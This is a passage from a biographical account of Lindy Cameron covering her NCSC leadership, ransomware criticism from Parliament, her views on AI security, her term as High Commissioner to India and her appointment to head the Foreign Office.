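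The email service started six months before Cameron arrived, so she largely inherited the programme. It grew well beyond government under her. Early Warning, which tells organisations about signs of trouble on their networks, began in May 2021 and sent 24.48 million notifications in the year to August 2023. The NCSC considered 258 of them serious enough for its incident team to follow up individually.

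The incident counts are harder to interpret, because the NCSC kept changing what it published. Its 2021 review gave 777 incidents, up from 723 the year before. The 2022 review mentioned only "hundreds", and the 2023 review later put the 2022 figure at 355. The drop probably reflects a narrower definition, as nothing else suggests that serious attacks halved. The table gives the later figures, and those for 2024 come from Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Cyber-Attacks Surge as Threats Hit Harder, Warns NCSC* (2024).

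| Year to August | Reports received | Handled by the incident team | Nationally significant | Most severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,226 | 355 | 63 | 1 |
| 2023 | 2,005 | 371 | 62 | 4 |
| 2024 | 1,957 | 430 | 89 | 12 |

The 64 per cent jump in reports in 2023 means little, because the NCSC attributed it to a change in data collection and said the figure could not be compared directly with earlier years. The Record's *Cyber incident reports hit ‘all-time high,’ warns UK NCSC* omitted this warning. The number of nationally significant incidents is a better guide, and it hardly changed between 2022 and 2023. But 13 of the 62 in 2023 came from a single flaw in Citrix software, so one product can change the total considerably. The rise in the most severe cases looks more worrying, though the numbers are small and Cameron was in charge for only part of the 2024 period.

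The number of serious ransomware attacks also levelled off. Eighteen attacks needed a nationally coordinated response in the 2022 review year, including those on a supplier to the NHS 111 medical helpline and on South Staffordshire Water. The following year, the NCSC managed 28 ransomware incidents and placed 18 in its more serious categories. It acknowledged that the true number of attacks was far higher because many victims never reported them.

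### Parliament's criticism

Cameron gave evidence on ransomware to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, a committee of MPs and peers, on 15 November 2023, alongside Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden and security minister Tom Tugendhat. She said Russia was by far the largest source of ransomware because it had many skilled people who could attack foreigners without fear of arrest. She found it hard to tell how far the state sponsored them. The NCSC had not seen the war in Ukraine increase this threat to the UK, nor had it seen any ransomware linked to China affect the country.

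Cameron said too much of her job was telling people that they still had not fixed things experts had been warning them about for 30 years. Power, water and transport companies had a further difficulty, because they were connecting old control equipment to the internet when it had not been designed for that. The NCSC had started a project to provide training and testing for such systems, but after a year it was dropping the original plan because private companies were doing this better than it had expected. It would concentrate instead on how a failure in one sector, such as electricity, would affect the others.

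The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy published *A hostage to fortune* on 13 December 2023. It warned of a high risk of a catastrophic ransomware attack "at any moment" and found that the government had not planned properly for one. It put most of the blame on the Home Office, which led the government's work on ransomware. According to The Record, a cyber security news site, the committee said that Suella Braverman, the former Home Secretary, had shown no interest in the subject. The committee wanted the Cabinet Office to take over the work with the NCSC and the National Crime Agency, and the Deputy Prime Minister to oversee it directly.

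Other criticisms concerned the government as a whole. Think Digital Partners' *UK critical services facing catastrophic ransomware attack* (2023) lists poor reporting of progress on the national cyber strategy and a computer crime law that was more than 30 years old. The committee asked the Foreign Office to look into legal action and sanctions against Russia.

Computer Weekly noted that the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy credited the NCSC and the government with solid work, even though large parts of the country's infrastructure remained vulnerable. The main criticism relevant to the NCSC was about money and skills. In the committee's *How big a threat is ransomware to the UK's national security?*, its chair, Dame Margaret Beckett, called the agencies dealing with ransomware under-resourced. The committee also wanted the NCSC to have funding to help local councils. It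 had heard from the leader of Redcar and Cleveland Council, which had been assured that its security was adequate before an attack left some departments working with pen and paper.

The government replied on 11 March 2024. It refused to take responsibility for ransomware away from the Home Office and argued that its existing regulations and strategy were enough. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that the committee accused the government of an "ostrich strategy".

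Later events mostly support the committee. Its letter *Ransomware attacks on UK businesses and organisations* (2025) listed long and costly cyber attacks that year on Marks and Spencer, the Co-op, Jaguar Land Rover and the Legal Aid Agency. None was the national catastrophe the committee had feared, but they did not suggest that the existing arrangements were enough. Police did better against ransomware gangs. Jamie MacColl, a researcher, told the committee's successor that British, American and Australian operations had been quite positive, though members also heard at that hearing that the operations had left the criminals more fragmented and arguably more dangerous.

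### Artificial intelligence

Cameron returned to Chatham House on 14 June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT had made large language models famous. These AI systems learn from huge amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language. Cameron (2023), in *Lindy Cameron at Cyber 2023, Chatham House*, compared the excitement about them with the excitement about the early internet, which she remembered from working as a management consultant in the 1990s. People had assumed then that everyone online would behave responsibly, so they gave little thought to security, and attackers were still using some of the resulting weaknesses.

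She argued that AI companies were likely to repeat the mistake, because security tends to come second when development is fast. Security would be difficult to add afterwards, and individual users could not be expected to carry the risk. Developers therefore had to work out in advance how someone might attack their systems and design against it, a principle known as secure by design. She told the BBC, in *AI must have better security, says top cyber official*, that she wanted producers to think about security and did not want consumers to have to worry about it.

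The NCSC's work on AI had three aims. The first was to help organisations understand the risks of using it. An attacker who tampers with the data a system learns from can make it misbehave later. The BBC described a test in which stickers on a stop sign made an image-recognition system read it as a speed limit. Staff might also type confidential information into a chatbot. The second aim was to help defenders use AI to detect attacks faster and more accurately. The third was to understand and disrupt its use by criminals and hostile states. Cameron gave the example of emails designed to deceive a particular person, which language models made much easier to write convincingly in a foreign language.

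The comparison with the internet is persuasive about cost, since old flaws have been expensive to repair, but it is less convincing about why competing companies would behave differently this time. She mostly wanted vendors to take more responsibility, though her own experience with boards suggested that good advice was often not enough. She also deliberately kept the speech narrow. She thought "dystopian hype" about AI might distract people from practical steps to secure it, and she did not discuss whether a system might be dangerous even if nobody had attacked it.

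Five months later the NCSC and its American counterpart, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, published *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*. The two agencies had written the guidelines with industry and 21 other agencies and ministries, and the NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security* describes them as the first of their kind to be agreed globally. Agencies from 18 countries endorsed them, including all the G7 members, Nigeria, Chile and Singapore. China, whose AI ambitions Cameron had singled out in June, was not one of the 18 countries.

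The guidelines follow an AI system through four stages:

- **Secure design:** developers identify the likely threats before they build anything.
- **Secure development:** they check the data, software and models that they take from others, and keep records of them.
- **Secure deployment:** they protect the finished model from theft and tampering, and prepare for incidents.
- **Secure operation and maintenance:** they watch how the system behaves, and manage updates.

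*Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, an NCSC blog post by Claire W, explains that the guidelines apply to companies that build an AI system from scratch or build on someone else's. Following them is voluntary.

In January 2024, shortly before Cameron left, the NCSC published an assessment of how AI would affect cyber attacks over the next two years. The agency expected more attacks with greater impact, mainly because AI would improve methods that attackers already used, such as researching targets and deceiving people. Cameron called the change evolutionary, not revolutionary. The agency also expected AI to add to the ransomware threat by helping less skilled criminals.

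Both documents now have successors. In May 2025 the NCSC published a new assessment running to 2027, which put more emphasis on speed. Attackers were already exploiting newly announced flaws within days, and the NCSC thought AI would almost certainly shorten that time further, leaving organisations even less time to install a fix than they had with Exchange. The UK government turned the guidelines into a code of practice in January 2025, with 13 principles and a fifth stage for disposing safely of old models and data. ETSI, a European standards body, based a technical specification on the code that year and a full European standard by early 2026. The code is still voluntary, but customers can write a published standard into a contract more easily than general guidance.

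### Departure

In December 2023 the NCSC confirmed that Cameron would leave in early 2024 for a diplomatic post, which turned out to be High Commissioner to India. According to The Record's *Lindy Cameron, head of UK NCSC, to leave cyber agency*, she had been expected to stay until 2025.

Felicity Oswald led the centre as interim chief executive until Richard Horne took over in the autumn of 2024. Landi (2024) reported in *National Cyber Security Centre names Richard Horne as new chief executive* that he came from the accountancy firm PwC, where he chaired the cyber security practice, and had earlier run cyber security at Barclays. GCHQ had replaced Cameron, a generalist, with a specialist, but Horne's view of the problem was much like hers. In December 2024 he said in *NCSC CEO’s speech to mark the launch of the NCSC Annual Review* (2024) that nothing had struck him more since he started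 than the "clearly widening gap" between the threat and the country's defences. He said that the NCSC had been publishing advice since it was founded and that far more organisations needed to act on it.

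## High Commissioner to India and head of the Foreign Office, from 2024

Cameron became High Commissioner to India in April 2024, soon after leaving the NCSC. She was the first woman in the post and had never run a diplomatic mission. A High Commissioner does the same job as an ambassador. Commonwealth countries still use the title, which dates from when they shared a monarch.

As High Commissioner, Cameron speaks for the British government in India, reports on Indian politics, lobbies Indian ministers and helps British companies and citizens there. She also leads the officials whom other British departments post to the country. She does not set British policy or decide what ministers will concede in a negotiation. The Department for Business and Trade handles trade talks, and the Home Office decides on visas. Her mission can still influence negotiations by telling the British government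 what the Indian government might accept and by keeping talks moving between visits, but very little of that work becomes public.

### The trade agreement

The biggest result of her term was the Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement (CETA), Britain's free trade deal with India. Talks had started in January 2022, more than two years before she arrived. According to the legal directory Chambers and Partners, they took fourteen rounds and ended on 6 May 2025. The last round had opened in January 2024, and talks then paused for India's general election, so the formal rounds were largely over when she took up her post, but the hardest political bargaining was not over. The trade ministers, Piyush Goyal and Jonathan Reynolds, restarted the talks in Delhi in February 2025 and signed the agreement in London on 24 July.

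The India-UK trade agreement came into force on 15 July 2026. The Hitavada's *Historic India-UK tradepact comes into force* (2026) reports that it covers 99 per cent of Indian goods entering Britain and 90 per cent of British goods entering India. These goods now face either no duty or a lower one. India's tariff on whisky, one of Britain's best-known exports, fell from 150 per cent to 75 per cent and will reach 40 per cent only after ten years. *India-UK CETA takes effect* (Raj, 2026) lists textiles, leather goods, jewellery, chemicals and marine products among the Indian exports that gain. Chicken, pork, eggs, rice and sugar are excluded.

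A separate social security agreement took effect on the same day. Free Press Journal's *'Today Marks A Defining Milestone'* reports that Indian employees on temporary postings to Britain, and their employers, are now exempt from British National Insurance for up to five years. The exemption was the most contested part of the package in Britain. Conservatives said it made Indian workers cheaper to employ than British ones. The government replied that it stopped people paying into two systems at once, that it applied equally to Britons in India and that Britain had similar arrangements with many other countries.

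The British government estimates that the trade deal will make the British economy £4.8 billion a year larger in the long run, a figure repeated in the British Footwear Association's *The countdown begins*. That is little more than 0.1 per cent of national income. Trade between the two countries was worth £48 billion in 2025. British exporters must register with the tax authority to get the lower tariffs, according to Business Wales, a Welsh government advice service.

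It is hard to say how much of this Cameron's mission achieved. Ministers and trade officials negotiated the terms, and the mission contributed most visibly afterwards, by promoting the deal. When it took effect, Harjinder Kang, Britain's trade commissioner for South Asia, unveiled a consignment of British goods at the Deputy High Commission in Mumbai. Kang had been Britain's chief negotiator for the agreement, so the British network in India knew it well. Cameron probably helped most with access and advice when talks restarted in early 2025, but that is a guess based on what High Commissioners normally do.

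### Vision 2035, technology and defence

On the day the trade ministers signed, Prime Ministers Keir Starmer and Narendra Modi endorsed a ten-year plan called Vision 2035. The plan covers trade, technology, defence, climate and education, and replaced an earlier roadmap that ran to 2030. Unlike the trade agreement, it is not a treaty and is not legally binding. The main check on progress is a yearly review by the two foreign ministers. A plan this broad needs contributions from many departments, and a diplomatic mission usually does much of the drafting and following up with them.

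Technology was the field closest to Cameron's previous job. In July 2024, three months after she arrived, Britain and India launched the Technology Security Initiative, which covers areas including telecoms, semiconductors, artificial intelligence, quantum computing and critical minerals. It aims to develop these technologies jointly and reduce dependence on suppliers that either country distrusts. The two national security advisers oversee it. Officials must have prepared most of it before Cameron could have had much influence, but her three years of warning about Chinese technology left her well placed to carry it out.

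During Starmer's visit to Mumbai in October 2025, the British government announced a £350 million contract to supply the Indian army with missiles made in Belfast, Cameron's home city.

Cameron left India with a video message on 16 October 2026. According to IANS's *Proud of what India, UK achieved together* (2026), she said she was proudest of the trade agreement and Vision 2035, and that her deputy, Ben Miller, would be Acting High Commissioner. She described the agreement as "boosting our economies together", but it had been in force for three months, which is too short a time to tell whether it was.

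### How the Foreign Office post fell vacant

Her next job had become vacant in unusually bitter circumstances. Sir Olly Robbins had become Permanent Under-Secretary in January 2025, just after the government chose the Labour politician Peter Mandelson as ambassador to Washington. Mandelson lost that post in September 2025 over his friendship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In April 2026 the Guardian reported that Mandelson had failed his security vetting before becoming ambassador.

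Starmer said it was "staggering" that nobody had told him Mandelson had failed vetting. According to Alliance News' *UK PM says "unforgivable" not told Mandelson failed vetting* (2026), the Foreign Office had overruled a recommendation from the government's vetting specialists. Starmer and Yvette Cooper, then Foreign Secretary, lost confidence in Robbins, and he was out of his job on the night of Thursday 16 April.

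Robbins gave the Foreign Affairs Committee a different account five days later, saying that his department had not overruled anyone because it had followed the proper process for making its own assessment. He also said the Foreign Office had to "put its foot down" to have Mandelson vetted before he started, despite a dismissive attitude in Downing Street (Brecknell, 2026, *Robbins*). If he was right, the department had been stricter than the prime minister's office, but that would not explain why Starmer heard about the result so late.

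Gus O'Donnell, a former head of the civil service, warned that the dismissal would have a "serious and sustained chilling effect" on serving officials and on people thinking of joining them (Markson, 2026, *Robbins sacking*). Officials who expect to be blamed in public have a reason to protect themselves instead of giving frank advice.

Robbins then applied for judicial review, arguing that the prime minister had no legal power to dismiss the head of the Diplomatic Service and had not followed a fair procedure, according to Morning Star's *Sacked Foreign Office chief applies for judicial review* (2026). The government settled before a judge ruled. In *The forced removals of senior civil servants*, the legal commentator David Allen Green cites a Guardian report that the payment was probably six figures. He counts Robbins as the fourth very senior official since 2020 to leave after displeasing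 ministers, and notes that the other three received between about £340,000 and £860,000. His explanation is that ministers have begun to treat officials like political colleagues, whom they can sack freely, although officials have contracts and unions.

The settlement left the legal question open for Robbins's successor. In October 2026 an MP asked whether the Foreign Secretary had delegated the power to dismiss the head of the Diplomatic Service. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Civil Servants* (2026), was that the Permanent Under-Secretary's contract and personnel policies govern the end of their service. This does not settle who may dismiss them. UK Parliament's *Olly Robbins* (2026) records that ministers declined to comment further when Baroness Finn, a Conservative peer, asked why the government had settled and what the dismissal had cost in total.

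### The appointment

Nick Dyer, the department's second permanent secretary, ran it while the government looked for a replacement. On 10 September 2026 the Cabinet Secretary, Dame Antonia Romeo, announced that Cameron would get the job, with the approval of the prime minister and the new Foreign Secretary, Ed Miliband. According to the government's announcement, *Lindy Cameron Appointed as New Permanent Under-Secretary, Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office*, she was chosen through an external competition chaired by the First Civil Service Commissioner, who is independent of ministers, and appointed for a fixed five-year term. Miliband said he was especially pleased to welcome the first woman in the post.

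Cameron reportedly beat two much more experienced diplomats, whom The News International's *Lindy Cameron makes history as first female FCDO permanent secretary* (2026) names as Dame Karen Pierce, a former ambassador to the United States, and Dame Barbara Woodward. The article is a poor source because it mixes in details of job cuts at an unrelated company, but the names are plausible. Romeo praised Cameron's record in security and diplomacy and her experience in development. Few career diplomats could match that combination, and the department now has to work in all three fields.

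Dyer told the International Development Committee on 15 September that Cameron was already in the office for the handover and would formally start on 19 October. This fits with her farewell to India the previous Friday. He expected to return to spending a reasonable share of his time on development, though he and Cameron had yet to agree the exact division of work. Sarah Champion, the committee's chair, called him a steadying figure after six years in his role. Cameron therefore took over a difficult department with an experienced deputy.

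Her three main duties can conflict. As principal accounting officer, she is personally accountable to Parliament for the department's spending. If she considers a minister's spending proposal improper or poor value, she can refuse to proceed without a written instruction, which makes the minister responsible. As the Foreign Secretary's most senior policy adviser, she has to help the same minister achieve their aims. As head of the Diplomatic Service, a role that comes with the post by convention, she is responsible for the staff who carry out the policy, including those who lose their jobs because of it.

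The Mandelson affair has added to this work. In October 2026 the government agreed that ministers would tell the Permanent Under-Secretary whom they wanted to appoint directly as an ambassador or High Commissioner. According to the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Mandelson report* (2026), the department will search public sources for possible problems and discuss them with the candidate, and the Permanent Under-Secretary will advise ministers on how to manage the risks. This should make it harder for a minister to claim ignorance. Cameron will not have a veto, and she would be an obvious person to blame if a check missed something.

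She had been in the job for five weeks when she appeared before the Foreign Affairs Committee on 24 November, alongside Miliband and Dyer.

### The department she took over

Boris Johnson's government created the FCDO in September 2020 by merging the Foreign Office with DFID. Johnson argued that Britain was giving different messages to the same countries, because diplomats pursued its interests while aid officials ran programmes worth far more money. He said one department could use diplomacy and aid towards the same ends. Three former prime ministers, including David Cameron, objected that Britain would lose expertise and standing abroad. Critics also feared that ministers would divert aid from the poorest people to countries useful to Britain.

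Supporters and opponents of merging the departments could both have found evidence in Lindy Cameron's earlier work. The quarrels in Iraq show the problems that separate departments can cause, but DFID staff worked well inside the embassies in Jordan and Lebanon without a merger.

Fewer people defend how the government carried out the merger. In November 2024 David Lammy, then Foreign Secretary, told the Foreign Affairs Committee that it "had gone very badly" and that morale was lower than it should be. He had an interest in blaming his predecessors, but he gave two of them some credit for starting to repair the damage. One was David Cameron, who had opposed the merger and then ran the merged department for eight months as Foreign Secretary. Labour did not reverse the merger, and another reorganisation would have caused more disruption.

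The aid budget shrank over the same period. Britain had met the United Nations target of spending 0.7 per cent of national income on aid every year since 2013. The government cut this to 0.5 per cent in 2021, citing the cost of the pandemic, and in February 2025 Starmer announced a further cut to 0.3 per cent by 2027 to pay for defence. The second cut takes about £6 billion a year from aid. Starmer argued that the threat from Russia left him no better choice. Anneliese Dodds, his development minister, resigned over the cut. She accepted that defence spending had to rise, but thought that taking all of the money from aid would harm Britain's influence and the people who relied on the aid.

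Ministers say the department can still achieve a lot by spending differently. Kirsty McNeill, who became development minister in 2026, told the International Development Committee that she would continue four changes already under way: from donor to investor, from delivering services to supporting other countries' systems, from grants to expertise, and from international to local leadership. Cameron had hoped for much the same from DFID in 2017, but she was discussing how to get more from a large budget. People in a war or a famine need food and medicine, which somebody has to pay for, so advice and investment are much less use to them.

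The department is also losing staff under a restructuring called FCDO 2030. Beyond the Vote's *Foreign Affairs Committee* (2025), a summary of a hearing with Robbins in July 2025, puts the planned reduction at 15 to 25 per cent by 2029. The department's running budget was to stay the same in cash terms, so inflation would reduce what it could buy each year. Between June and August 2026, before Cameron started, 375 civil servants left under the scheme, according to UK Parliament's *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office* (2026).

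A department with much less aid to manage arguably needs fewer people, but the cuts risk removing staff it cannot easily replace. Experienced humanitarian advisers were already scarce at DFID, which had a far larger budget.
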